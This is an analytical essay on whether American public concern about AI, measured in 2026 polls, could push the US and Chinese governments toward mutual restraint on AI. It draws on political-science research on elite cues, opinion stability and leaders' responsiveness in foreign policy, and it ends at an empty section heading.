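# Elite cues and whether public opinion could push governments toward AI restraint

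## What public opinion would have to do to bring about restraint

Political scientists have argued for about a century over whether ordinary citizens have their own views on foreign policy and whether leaders heed them. The same questions now apply to AI. The United States and China are competing to build the most capable systems, and many Americans fear where this will lead. Their fear might push the two governments to limit AI together. It might also fade, or turn into support for winning, as people adopt their leaders' talk of a race.

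In autumn 2026 most Americans were worried about AI, but President Donald Trump refused to slow it down. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported a September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% too slowly. In Quinnipiac University's poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five differently worded surveys rather than rely on one, and found more negative than positive views in all five. Trump said "Whoever wins AI, wins" in remarks that Garekar (2026) reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

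Trump's remark is an example of race framing, which presents AI mainly as a contest the country must win against a rival state. The alternative considered here is mutual restraint, in which rival states together accept limits on AI development or use. Even a strict rule is not mutual restraint if Washington imposes it only on American companies.

Political scientists use "elites" to mean people whose public statements on an issue get wide coverage, such as officials, party leaders, company heads, generals and prominent experts. An elite cue is a signal from such a person that others use as a shortcut in forming an opinion. For example, a voter who has never thought about computer chips might come to favour a chip export ban after hearing a trusted senator call it essential. This isn't foolish, since few people have the time to study chips.

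### From worry to a joint limit

For public concern to produce mutual restraint, four things have to hold together:

1. People hold the concern with some independence from their leaders, so that a new message from the top does not dissolve it.
2. Leaders expect to pay for ignoring it.
3. The pressure favours a joint limit, and does not stop at domestic rules or swing round to victory.
4. Something moves the rival government too, or at least reassures it.

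A failure at any one of these stops the process, however large the majorities are elsewhere.

To bring about restraint, public opinion would have to be independent of elite cues, and the evidence that it is independent is mixed. El Baz and Bach (2026), in *Americans Say AI Benefits Are Not Worth the Risks*, split Republicans by whether they support Trump's "Make America Great Again" movement. Among those outside the movement, 54% said there was not enough regulation of technologies like AI, compared with 40% of those inside it. Trump's followers could be taking their cue from him, in which case their worry would last only as long as he let it. People who dislike regulation could also have joined his movement in the first place, and a single survey cannot separate the two explanations. Four in ten of all respondents said they knew too little to weigh AI's risks against its benefits, and people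 without a settled view are the most likely to adopt one from someone else. But the share who judged the risks not worth the benefits rose from 27% to 39% in a year when the administration was arguing for less regulation. Cues from the White House do not explain that rise, though cues from other elites may.

Even if people's concern about AI is their own rather than a product of elite cues, it matters only if it constrains leaders, meaning that they act differently because of what the public thinks or what they expect it to think. Whether it does depends largely on salience, the weight a person gives an issue, especially when voting. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) discusses a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI among their two top issues. A president who saw those numbers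 in June 2026 could have ignored the fear at little risk.

That reading assumes that voters will go on caring as little as they do now. Latent opinion is the reaction politicians expect from voters later, and a cautious politician worries about it more than about current polls. Jain drew a comparison with *Roe v. Wade*, the court ruling that had protected abortion rights in the United States. Polls before it was overturned showed that ending it was unpopular, but gave little indication of how badly Republicans would suffer in 2022 as a result. Public reaction to an AI disaster could likewise be much stronger than earlier polls suggested. Politicians can't learn the size of that reaction from surveys in advance, so they have to guess, and some will underestimate it.

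Public worry about AI can also fail to produce pressure for restraint, because people may support developing a technology that worries them if they believe a rival already has it. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 48% of Americans opposed the United States developing AI-enabled weapons that act autonomously, while 39% were in favour. When Gallup then asked respondents to suppose that other nations had developed such weapons first, 53% were in favour and 32% opposed.

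The people who changed their answer may still support restraint. Plausibly, many of them would prefer that nobody had these weapons but don't want their own side to give them up alone. They would welcome a joint limit, but without one they support building. Which way they lean depends on what they believe China is doing, and they have to rely largely on elites for that information. Elite cues can therefore influence even people whose concern was quite independent at the start.

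Public pressure might lead an American president to offer China a joint limit on AI, but the Chinese government does not face American voters. It would need its own reasons to accept, and grounds for believing that the offer would outlast the next American election. Americans would also need grounds for trusting China, and without them a deal could fail even if the president wanted it. In an older poll by America's New Majority Project, a political group, 74% of Americans and 66% of Democrats did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement limiting AI. The poll is too old to measure opinion in 2026, but it shows why opponents could easily attack a deal that voters like in principle but expect China to cheat on. More generally, however, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2025) found that a majority of Americans favoured cooperation and engagement with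 China, although Republicans remained focused on limiting its rise.

Domestic politics can in theory help one government reassure another. An audience cost is the political damage a leader suffers at home for saying one thing publicly and then doing another. If American voters would punish a president for breaking a public promise to limit AI, Beijing has somewhat more reason to believe the promise. It has less reason to believe it if voters would punish only weakness towards China.

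### Rules for companies and limits between states

Much of the polling that seems to favour restraint concerns American companies. Quinnipiac University found that 86% of respondents would require AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. When asked about the pace at which AI companies in the U.S. should develop powerful systems, 30% chose stopping until someone can evaluate the systems' safety, and another 47% chose slowing down. These results suggest that most Americans want limits on companies such as OpenAI and Google, but they don't show what Americans would accept in an agreement with China.

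Some pollsters have included the risk of falling behind in their questions. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reported a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found that a majority supported stricter rules even at the risk of losing the American lead. These questions are a harder test of support for restraint than a plain question about safety, but the restraint they describe is still unilateral.

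Public support for domestic AI rules may not extend to a treaty with China. Many people willing to slow down while China carries on would probably be happier to do so if China slowed down too, but a treaty requires things that a domestic rule does not. It may involve foreign inspectors or an international agency with power over American laboratories, and it requires some trust in the other party. It also means giving up on winning, at least within the area the treaty covers, and plenty of people want both safety and victory. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that in an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important for the government, and slightly under half said the same of competing with China. Those shares add up to well over 100%, so at least roughly a quarter of adults must hold both views.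 They might reject a treaty that froze the American lead, even though domestic safety standards would satisfy them.

Domestic rules can also relieve public pressure without producing mutual restraint. If Congress required independent testing of new models, it could tell voters with some justification that it had listened, without any American official having to talk to a Chinese one. That might still be a good result for public safety.

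Fewer surveys ask about joint limits directly, and the results are encouraging for supporters of such limits. Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) asked about regulations on AI programs and on deepfakes, and separately about an international treaty to ban AI weapons that fire autonomously. Majorities of both parties backed every proposal. CISSM, a security-studies centre at the University of Maryland, reported that 74% favoured a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons with an international agency to enforce it, including 75% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats. Respondents answered after considering arguments on both sides, including that a ban could give the upper hand to enemies who decide to use such weapons. Support was down from 81% in 2024. A larger limitation is that the treaty covers only one kind of weapon, and a voter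 could easily support it but reject a ceiling on how capable any AI system may become.

### A domestic issue and a foreign one

Most research on elite cues and foreign policy concerns war, where citizens see little for themselves and governments control much of the information. AI is only partly like war, because people can form opinions about it without prompting from officials. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate around the clock, and that his main worry was losing jobs, including his own. People also form opinions from using chatbots or from having a data centre planned nearby.

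The same people also depend on others for what they know about China's progress, and many recognize that they are unsure. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 36% thought China was more advanced in AI, 12% thought the United States was, and 33% could not say. Trump claimed in September that America was leading, yet even among Republicans in Pew's June survey, 30% put China ahead and 17% put the United States ahead. Americans have evidently not absorbed every claim their leaders make about the contest. Still, the belief that China is ahead fits the framing of AI as a race, perhaps better than the belief that the race is won.

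The law also mixes domestic and foreign matters. In June 2026 the White House banned two advanced models made by the American company Anthropic for a couple of weeks, fearing that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. As Garekar noted, it had to use export-control law because the United States had no safety law specific to AI. The government therefore addressed the safety of an American product with a law meant for dealings with foreigners.

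Findings about war should therefore partly carry over to AI. They probably apply better to questions about what China is doing and whether it would keep an agreement than to questions about jobs or the conduct of companies. Mutual restraint involves both kinds of question, so there is reason to be cautious about applying any single experiment to it.

Americans' views on domestic AI policy don't fully follow party lines either. In an early 2026 survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris, Trump's Democratic opponent in 2024, would have handled various issues better than he had. On AI regulation, 22% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans said she would have done about the same, far more cross-party agreement than on other issues. Many voters may not have received a clear party cue yet. If so, opinion measured in 2026 could shift considerably once the parties take firmer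 sides.

### How the race became official language

Race framing had become government policy more than a year before the polls of autumn 2026. In January 2025 Trump signed an executive order calling for America to retain dominance in AI and ordering an action plan. The administration published the plan on July 23, 2025, under the title "Winning the Race" (Ford, 2025, *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*). *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025) opens by declaring the country "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, compares the contest with the space race, and calls itself a "roadmap to victory". According to the plan, whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. If that is true, coming second is very damaging, and anything that slows American companies helps the rival.

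The plan applies this reasoning to both domestic rules and diplomacy. At home, it recommends steering federal AI funding away from states with burdensome AI regulations. Abroad, it recommends countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies, including the United Nations and the G20, where governments might otherwise discuss joint limits. The plan does address some dangers, recommending that the government test advanced models for risks involving cyberattacks and biological weapons. But its chapter on diplomacy proposes no limit that China would share, and the measures it recommends for dealing with rivals are mostly export controls.

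Pew Research Center pointed out that Joe Biden, as president, also stressed keeping AI technology from adversaries like China. The 2025 plan went further by organising the whole policy around victory. In Pew's survey, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats called American leadership in AI extremely or very important, but that gap alone does not show whether the White House persuaded Republicans or merely agreed with them.

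### Four positions

Political scientists disagree about where the chain from concern to mutual restraint is weakest, and their answers fall into four positions.

According to one view, most people have no firm opinions on foreign policy and take their views from elites. This suspicion goes back to the mid-century "Almond–Lippmann consensus" that mass opinion on foreign policy was unstable and poorly informed. Adherents dispute that public concern about AI is independent of elite influence, and they doubt that leaders need to fear public opinion if they can reshape it.

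The opposing view is that the public judges for itself, mostly sensibly and based on events, and that leaders respond because ignoring public concern would hurt them politically. On this view, any remaining doubt is about whether public pressure favours a joint limit and whether China would go along with one.

On one view, the public constrains leaders only when elites disagree openly, because citizens then hear a credible case against the government's policy. Proponents argue that both the independence of public opinion and the political risk of ignoring it depend on that disagreement.

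The remaining position is that leaders fear voters will punish them for their conduct, such as breaking a public promise or backing down before a rival, more than they fear disagreement over policy. Its proponents dispute the assumption that leaders lose votes by ignoring public worry, and they question whether pressure can favour a joint limit if signing one looks like weakness. On this account, who signs may matter, because a leader known for toughness towards rivals (a hawk) may politically survive a deal that would ruin one known for accommodation (a dove). The same punishments affect whether Beijing has reason to believe an American promise.

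## The view that the public follows its leaders

If most people have no firm opinions on foreign policy, polls about AI are a poor guide to what they will think after their leaders have spent a year describing AI development as a race. The first writers to raise such doubts thought ordinary citizens knew too little to judge. The modern argument relies more on surveys that follow the same people over time.

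### The early doubts

Walter Lippmann, an American journalist, argued in 1922 that most people are too busy earning a living to become the informed citizens that democratic theory describes. According to Holsti's *Public Opinion and Foreign Policy* (1992), Lippmann thought the problem was worst in foreign affairs, because people have little direct experience of them and rely on mental pictures that may bear little resemblance to events abroad. He also doubted that newspapers could correct those pictures, partly because he had studied how the *New York Times* covered the Russian revolution.

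By 1955 Lippmann considered the public dangerous as well as uninformed. He wrote that public opinion had been "destructively wrong at the critical junctures", forcing governments to be too pacifist in peacetime and too warlike in war. The political scientist Gabriel Almond had reached a similar conclusion in 1950 from polling data. *Foreign Policy and the Electoral Connection* (Aldrich, Gelpi and colleagues, 2006) describes how Almond studied a Gallup question about the country's most important problem. Americans named international issues only after a war or crisis had begun, and he concluded that their views on foreign policy were passing moods based on little knowledge.

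Almond's conclusion was stronger than his evidence supported. The Gallup question measures salience, and a person can support an alliance for decades without ever calling it the country's most important problem.

Holsti drew three propositions from the research of this period: public opinion on foreign policy is volatile, it lacks structure, and it has little effect on policy. Opinion has structure when a person's views fit together, so that knowing one helps to predict the others. The third proposition fits poorly with Lippmann's view that the public had far too much influence, but later researchers mostly found that officials gave public opinion little attention. One State Department official told the political scientist Bernard Cohen, "To hell with public opinion". But Holsti points out that Cohen had interviewed the kind of official who has least to fear from elections.

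The modern view keeps Lippmann's suspicion that most people's opinions have little basis. It drops his idea of a public veto, because a public that forces its government into bad decisions is not following its leaders.

The best-known evidence for that suspicion comes from *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964), which used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. People's answers in 1956 only modestly predicted their answers in 1958, and predicted their answers in 1960 less well. Converse concluded that many people had "non-attitudes", meaning they had no real opinion and answered only because an interviewer had asked.

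Answers were still unstable thirty years later. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, looked at Americans who were asked in 1990 and again in 1992 whether the government should provide more services or fewer. On a seven-point scale, 22% chose the same point both times and another 32% stayed in roughly the same area. But 17% moved a long way, 21% had an opinion in only one of the two interviews, and 7% had none in either. Among those who took the most extreme position against government services in 1990, one in five favoured more services two years later.

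Some of this instability comes from vague questions. Few people know whether they are a five or a six on a scale of government services, so they might give different answers without having changed their minds. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, a 1974 reply to Converse, rejected the idea that only 20% to 30% of Americans had true attitudes, and other researchers found that opinion across the whole public was fairly stable. Still, Zaller found that answers were less stable among people who knew less about politics, a difference that vague questions alone would not explain.

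People can also lack the facts they need to form an opinion. At the height of the Korean War, when American troops were fighting Chinese troops, a pollster asked Americans whether China had a Communist government. Almost a quarter answered "don't know", according to Aldrich and colleagues. Many Americans in 2026 were also unsure whether China or the United States was ahead in AI, though that is a much harder question.

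### How a message becomes an opinion

If people's survey answers reflect little settled opinion, something else must determine them. The most influential account is Zaller's receive-accept-sample model, named for its three steps, which he set out in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992).

1. **Receive.** A person comes across a political message and understands it. People who pay more attention to politics receive more messages.
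2. **Accept.** The person takes the message on board or rejects it. People tend to reject messages that conflict with their predispositions, meaning lasting leanings such as loyalty to a party. But they can do this only if they know enough to notice the conflict, as a course handout titled *John Zaller's RAS Model* explains.
3. **Sample.** When a pollster asks a question, the person doesn't look up a stored opinion. He or she averages over whatever relevant ideas come to mind, and recent ones come to mind most easily.

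Sampling explains how someone can give different answers without being confused or dishonest. Suppose a woman has already accepted both that AI threatens her job and that China must not get ahead. If a pollster calls after she has read about layoffs, she may say she wants AI slowed down. A month later, after a news report on Chinese chips, she may say she opposes any delay.

The first two steps determine who changes. A person has to receive a message and then accept it, so the chance of change is the chance of reception multiplied by the chance of acceptance:

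P(change) = P(receive) × P(accept, having received)

Take a message that conflicts with the predispositions of everyone in the audience, such as a Republican president's argument reaching Democrats. These numbers are invented for illustration:

| Attention to politics | Chance of receiving | Chance of accepting | Chance of changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Moderate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
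| High | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |

People who pay moderate attention to politics change their views most, because they hear a good deal about it without knowing enough to resist the other side's message. The least attentive would believe the message fairly easily but seldom hear it. The most attentive nearly always hear it but usually reject it because they recognise that it comes from the other side.

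Informing people therefore may not make them more independent. Paying a little more attention to politics can make a person easier to persuade. People who pay much more attention are better able to resist the other side, but they also hear more messages from their own.

### United and divided elites

The pattern changes when leaders of both parties send the same message, because attentive people then have no partisan reason to reject it. If acceptance is 0.6 in all three groups, the chances of change become 0.12, 0.30 and 0.54 from the least to the most attentive group, so the most attentive are the most likely to shift toward supporting the policy.

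When elites disagree, people hear two opposing messages. Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, adapted the model to this case, where the outcome also depends on which message is more intense. Attentive Democrats and Republicans each accept their own leaders' message and reject the other party's, so the two groups polarise. Inattentive people in both parties hear less of either message and stay closer together.

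Zaller's main evidence is the Vietnam War. In 1964 the Senate voted 88 to 2 to authorise force, and nearly all prominent politicians supported the policy. An antiwar message then began to appear, but the pro-war message remained much louder. Between 1964 and 1966 highly informed liberals turned against the war, while moderately informed liberals became more supportive of it. In Zaller's model, they diverged because only the most attentive had picked up the quieter antiwar message. The divergence is hard to explain if liberals were simply working out what their values implied.

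Attentive people also switch sides when their party does. In 2007, when the Republican George W. Bush was president, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to consider the budget deficit a very important problem. By 2011, under the Democrat Barack Obama, Republicans were more likely to think so. In both years, the gap was widest among the best informed, although they were best able to judge the deficit for themselves.

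A sudden announcement can have a very large effect on opinion. In 1971, while a survey of Republican activists was under way, President Richard Nixon went on television to impose wage and price controls, a major government intervention in the economy. Support for price controls among the activists rose from 37% before the speech to 82% after it. Zaller expects that support fell back when the controls worked badly.

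### Casualties and party cues in wartime

War is a demanding test of this view because people could judge a war by its death toll, without much help from politicians. *In Time of War* (2009), by the political scientist Berinsky, uses opinion data from the Second World War to the Iraq War to compare the influence of casualties with that of partisan cues, meaning what people's leaders tell them about the war.

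Zaller considers the book the most important study of war and public opinion in twenty years and concludes that it largely vindicates the importance of cues.

Berinsky made an exception for major attacks on the United States. MIT Political Science's *Research from Prof. Adam Berinsky's 2009 book In the Time of War* describes public support for wars as responding to Pearl Harbor and the attacks of September 11, 2001, but otherwise mostly following "partisan and group-based political conflict" at home. An AI disaster on that scale might change opinion regardless of what leaders wanted. Even then, it would be hard to separate the disaster's effect from that of leaders' cues, because leaders of both parties also united after those attacks.

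### Voters who adopt their candidate's position

Voters tend to agree with the candidate they support, but a single survey cannot show whether the loyalty or the opinion came first. This applies to Trump's followers and their views on AI regulation.

Lenz (2012), in *Follow the Leader?*, addressed this problem with panel surveys, in which researchers interview the same people more than once. A voter might support a candidate in June but disagree with him about pensions. By November the campaign has made pensions prominent, and she has learned where he stands. She should move towards his opponent if she votes on policy, or change her mind about pensions if she follows her candidate. Lenz found that voters rarely switched candidates over policy and often adopted their candidate's view.

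He found this in data from American presidential elections between 1948 and 2008 and from elections in Britain and the Netherlands, according to *Voters' choices based on performance, not policy (2012)*, an account of the book from the University of California, Berkeley. The share of voters who correctly identified the parties' policies in two interviews never passed 50%. Many voters therefore could not have chosen a party for its policies, because they didn't know what the policies were.

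*Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming* (Lenz 2009) used panel data to reanalyse four cases that researchers had attributed to priming, an effect in which campaigns make voters give more weight to a prominent issue when judging candidates. Lenz concluded that voters had learned the parties' positions and changed their own opinions to match. Campaigners often assume that making an issue such as AI prominent will turn existing worry into votes. Lenz's evidence suggests that people may instead learn what their party wants them to think.

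Voters did punish leaders for poor performance, such as a weak economy. A president could therefore lose votes over AI if it caused mass unemployment or a serious accident while he was in office, even if voters had never objected to his AI policy. That would give him a reason to avoid visible harm before the next election, but only an indirect reason to negotiate with China. If the worst harms seemed likely to come after he left office, he would have little reason to act.

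These findings have limits. Lenz accepts that some voters care deeply about policy, but he thinks they have usually chosen a candidate before the campaign begins, so surveys that start with the campaign would miss their choice. Abortion, which Zaller discusses at length, is an example. Some Americans who cared strongly about it switched parties rather than change their views. AI was not yet that kind of issue for most people in 2026, when few voters ranked it among their top concerns.

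Public opinion on AI may be unusually easy to influence because the issue is new. Tesler (2015) argues in *Priming Predispositions and Changing Policy Positions* that the effect of attention to an issue depends on how settled people's views are. New information tends to make people rely more on views they hold firmly, but they tend to change views that are still forming to fit older loyalties, such as party. A lasting surge of attention to AI could therefore divide Americans by party even though they were not very divided initially.

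### What following a leader changes

People can do what a leader recommends without believing what he tells them. Trump resisted wearing a face mask early in the COVID-19 pandemic, then endorsed masks on July 1, 2020. Konechni (2026) compared survey answers from the same people before and after the endorsement. Mask wearing among Republicans rose enough to close about 40% of the gap with Democrats, but their beliefs about whether masks worked did not detectably change. By analogy, Trump's supporters might accept an AI agreement with China if he signed it, while still expecting China to cheat.

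Opinions that people take from leaders may also be shallow. Zaller discusses experiments in which researchers paid respondents for correct answers to factual questions about politics, such as the state of the economy. Payment considerably reduced the usual gap between Democrats and Republicans, which suggests that some people had been repeating their party's line without quite believing it. Nobody had shown the same for questions about policy, which have no correct answer to pay for. But the finding raises the possibility that some support for an AI race would also be insincere, and would disappear once racing had obvious downsides.

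The most serious difficulty is that leaders choose which messages to send. President John F. Kennedy privately doubted that the United States could stay in Vietnam, but he told a journalist in 1963 that he could not give up territory to the Communists and still win re-election. He never tried to persuade Americans to accept defeat there, presumably because he expected to fail. Researchers can study only the messages that politicians send. If politicians avoid messages they expect voters to reject, these studies will overstate how persuasive an average message would be.

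Zaller accepts this criticism of his earlier work. He still thinks the model explains what happens after a leader sends a message, but he no longer thinks it shows that leaders can make the public believe whatever they like. If politicians persuaded the public to see AI as a race with China, that would not prove that the public would have accepted any message. Politicians might have chosen that framing because they expected voters to fear China anyway.

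### Whether following is reasonable

Many people who follow a cue are behaving sensibly. A senator on the intelligence committee probably knows more about chip exports than most voters. If she also shares their values, copying her position may bring them closer to the view they would reach after months of study than an afternoon of reading would. Lenz doesn't consider voters stupid and remarks that they "have better things to do with their lives".

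This defence depends on voters having reason to believe that the leader they follow is well informed and wants roughly what they want. Lenz found that voters often followed a favourite candidate even when they did not know the candidate's general ideology. The reversal on the budget deficit is also hard to defend as trust in expertise, since a change of president alone would not make the deficit a problem for one party and end the problem for the other.

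Good cues are harder to find on AI, and a voter could reasonably listen to officials or to the heads of AI companies and still be misled. Officials may have secret intelligence about Chinese progress, but they can also gain politically from making a rival look threatening. Company heads understand the technology better than most officials do, but regulation could cost them money or hurt their competitors more than it hurts them.

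Public opinion that follows leaders is not independent of them, even if following is reasonable. A trusted senator's support for a limit on AI may be a good reason for someone else to support it. But that person's support can disappear when the senator changes her mind, and a president can weaken it by persuading her.

### What the view predicts for AI

On this view, if leaders of both parties agree that AI is a race, support for winning it should rise among Democrats and Republicans alike, especially among people who follow politics closely. Fear of AI need not fall much, because a person can accept that AI is dangerous and conclude that America must therefore build it first. Polls could go on showing widespread worry while support for a joint limit declined. If attentive people in both parties instead became steadily more favourable to a joint limit while all prominent leaders talked only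 of a race, that would be strong evidence against the view.

If the parties split, with Republican leaders calling for victory and Democratic leaders for an agreement with China, attentive voters should move apart. The national average might barely change, so a pollster who looked only at the average could miss the polarisation. Some moderately attentive Democrats might move towards supporting the race if the president's message were much more prominent, as moderately informed liberals moved towards supporting the war in Vietnam. Support for an agreement would then depend heavily on which party held power, and Beijing would have little reason to expect that support to last. Lenz's findings suggest that many Democrats would repeat their party's position on AI without changing their vote because of it.

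The prediction is less definite if the split does not follow party lines. Company heads and scientists might disagree with the president, for example, or both parties might divide internally. Voters could not then use party loyalty to decide whom to believe, so their opinions would depend largely on whom they trusted and which message they heard more often.

Zaller once gave experts a large role in such cases. His 1992 book included a parable about Purple Land, an imaginary country where experts work out good policies and politicians pass them on to the public. He later gave up that account, partly because activists had done far more than scientists to shape the parties' positions on abortion. If AI is similar, warnings from researchers will have a limited effect until organised groups such as unions or churches take them up and press a party to act. Members of those groups may also trust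 their own leaders more than the president, especially on matters that affect them directly, such as jobs. That would make it somewhat harder for a president to weaken public support for restraint, but the support would still depend on what those leaders chose to tell their members.

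## The view that the public judges for itself and leaders respond

In July 2014 Israel bombed and then invaded Gaza after a barrage of rockets, and leaders of both American parties took its side. The Senate unanimously passed a resolution that blamed Hamas, the armed group in control of Gaza. In Zaller's model, such agreement should lead attentive voters in both parties to adopt their leaders' view, but many Democrats did not. In a Pew poll that month, 60% of Republicans blamed Hamas for the violence, while 29% of Democrats blamed Hamas and 26% blamed Israel. In a Gallup poll, 47% of Democrats called Israel's actions unjustified and 31% backed them. In *A Bottom-Up Theory of Public Opinion about Foreign Policy*, Kertzer and Zeitzoff (2017) ask why the public so often disagrees with leaders if it only repeats what leaders say.

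One episode doesn't refute the model, since Democrats could have heard criticism of Israel from journalists or activists. But many political scientists think such cases are common. They think the public as a whole has fairly stable and sensible opinions on foreign policy, and that leaders act on those opinions because they expect to suffer politically if they ignore them.

### Steady majorities

Converse and Zaller had found that many individuals gave different answers from one interview to the next. The political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro looked at the public as a whole and argued in *The Rational Public* (1992) that its opinions were mostly stable and changed for understandable reasons. Aldrich and colleagues report the pair's 1988 figures for foreign policy. These cover 425 questions, drawn from a collection of more than 6,000, that pollsters had asked at least twice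 between 1935 and 1982. On 51% of them, opinion varied by six percentage points or less, which Page and Shapiro counted as no change. On another 22% it varied by less than ten points. Only about a quarter showed a larger shift, over a period that included the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam.

Page and Shapiro traced the larger shifts in public opinion to events abroad. Holsti gave an example of such a shift in a talk printed in American Diplomacy's *Bridging Gaps in the Study of Public Opinion and American Foreign Policy* (1998). By the mid-1980s, he said, Americans ranked the Soviet Union only about eighth among threats to their country, tied with the greenhouse effect. The Cold War had not ended, and the US government was still spending heavily on weapons to deter Soviet forces.

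Opinion on Vietnam also looked more coherent once researchers asked better questions. In a 1967 study by the political scientist Sidney Verba and his colleagues, 88% of Americans supported negotiating with the Vietcong, the Communist guerrillas in South Vietnam, and 81% opposed withdrawing American troops. Aldrich and colleagues treat this combination as a moderate position, held by people who wanted neither to surrender nor to fight on to total victory. Americans who want AI under human control and also want to stay ahead of China may be taking a similar position.

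### Why errors cancel, and when they do not

Average opinion can be steady even when individual answers are erratic. A person's answer on a given day is partly a settled leaning and partly error, from causes such as a misheard question or a recent headline. If people's errors are unrelated, answers that are too high offset answers that are too low. The typical error in the average is then σ/√N, where σ is the typical size of one person's error and N is the number of people polled. For example, if each person is typically off by 20 points on a 100-point scale, the average of 1,000 people is typically off by about 0.6 points.

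This stops working when everyone hears the same slanted message, because the errors then point the same way. Let ρ be the share of the error (strictly, of its variance) that people have in common:

typical error in the average = σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

If the correlation between people's errors (ρ) is just 0.1, the average of 1,000 people is typically off by 6.4 points. Polling a million people would reduce that only to 6.3 points. Page and Shapiro accepted that officials who control information can mislead the public as a whole. Framing AI as a race with China could produce such a shared error if it exaggerated China's progress, and so could a frightening film about AI that most of the country had seen.

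Guessing also affects the results of yes-or-no questions. Suppose that 70% of people have a real opinion on a treaty, and 70% of them favour it, while everyone else answers at random. The poll will show 64% in favour, which is still a majority but smaller than the 70% among people with a real opinion. If the wording nudges the guessers towards "yes", however, their answers no longer cancel out and can create a majority that doesn't exist among people with real opinions.

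The harder objection is that public opinion can be stable without being independent of leaders. Leaders of both American parties described the Soviet Union as an adversary for four decades, so steady public hostility towards it would fit Zaller's account as well as Page and Shapiro's. Some opinions are also unstable. Logan (2025), in *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, notes that survey experiments have found public support for using nuclear weapons to be high and easily changed. He links this to the issue's low salience and the public's low knowledge of it, and both conditions also applied to AI in 2026.

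### Judging the aim of a policy

Cases where a president wanted public support and did not get it are better evidence that the public judges for itself. Bruce Jentleson, a political scientist, argued in 1992 that Americans were a "pretty prudent public" whose support for military action depended on its main aim. They were more willing to use force to stop a state from attacking others than to change another country's government. Ronald Reagan was a popular president and a gifted speaker, but he never won majority support for arming the rebels trying to overthrow Nicaragua's government. In 1998 Jentleson and Rebecca Britton extended the argument to humanitarian missions.

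Other researchers accept that the public weighs such things but disagree about which matters most. Peter Feaver and Christopher Gelpi think people tolerate casualties mainly when they expect to win, and Eichenberg (2005) came to a similar conclusion in *Victory Has Many Friends*. Steven Kull and his colleagues stress other countries' support for the mission. If Kull is right, Americans might be more willing to support an AI agreement that many governments had endorsed than a private bargain between the United States and China.

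Gallup found that support for autonomous weapons rose when respondents imagined other nations building them first. Jentleson's argument suggests that these respondents may have been judging prudently rather than falling for race framing, since a person could support arming in defence against a rival's weapon while opposing a race to dominate. But presidents can describe nearly any weapons programme as defensive, and voters have few means of checking.

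The public can also become prudent only after the important decisions have been made. Maxey (2025), in *Public Beliefs about the Role of Military Force*, found that Americans deferred to the president at the start of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, which allowed institutional changes that later governments could not easily reverse. The public later grew sceptical of both wars, though it still broadly supported an active role abroad. If public opinion on AI took several years to correct itself, the correction might not be much use.

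### Peers against leaders

Kertzer and Zeitzoff tested whether people follow leaders more than they follow one another. The Weatherhead Center's *Elite Cues or Social Cues* describes their five survey experiments, run on about 4,500 American adults between 2014 and 2016. Each participant read a made-up newspaper article, which they believed was real, about a foreign policy debate in Washington. One article was about a plan to station more American forces in Asia in response to a rising China.

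The researchers varied two cues and kept the rest of the article the same. The elite cue was the position of politicians. In some experiments a veteran member of Congress from one party endorsed the plan, and in others the article described the parties as divided or as united behind it. The peer cue reported that other people taking the survey broadly supported or broadly opposed the plan, and in some experiments these people shared the reader's ideology. Control groups read articles without such cues. Because readers were assigned to groups at random, differences between the groups show the effect of the cues.

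Peer cues moved people's opinions consistently, while the effect of elite cues varied widely by issue. Kertzer and Zeitzoff conclude that peer cues were "at least as strong" as those from political elites. Trump voters and people who distrusted government took less notice of party leaders. People's existing outlook, measured with questions about whether force works and how far America should lead in the world, influenced their opinions more than either cue did.

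This supports only part of the claim that the public judges for itself. One of the issues was American compliance with the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes, which few Americans can have thought about. Participants still shifted towards whatever the other respondents were said to believe, so they were following other people, though not politicians. Zaller could also accept that prior outlook is important, because in his model lasting predispositions determine which messages people accept.

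The elite cues were also fairly weak. A single quotation from a member of Congress is very different from months of speeches by a president the reader admires. Trump's voters ignored party leaders in 2016, but that is little evidence that they would ignore Trump, the leader who matters most to them on AI.

Good Authority's *How worried are you about an impending trade war* reports similar evidence from a study of opinion on the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a proposed trade agreement among Pacific countries. Learning where the parties in Congress stood affected people's views, but less than learning what fellow party members thought did.

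If people do look to one another, polls about AI can help sustain concern. A Republican who worries about AI and reads that most Americans think it is moving too fast learns that her worry is common, whatever the president says. But Kertzer and Zeitzoff warn about disinformation from below, and a foreign government or a company could exploit the same tendency by using fake accounts to make a minority view look like the majority view.

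### What leaders expect from voters

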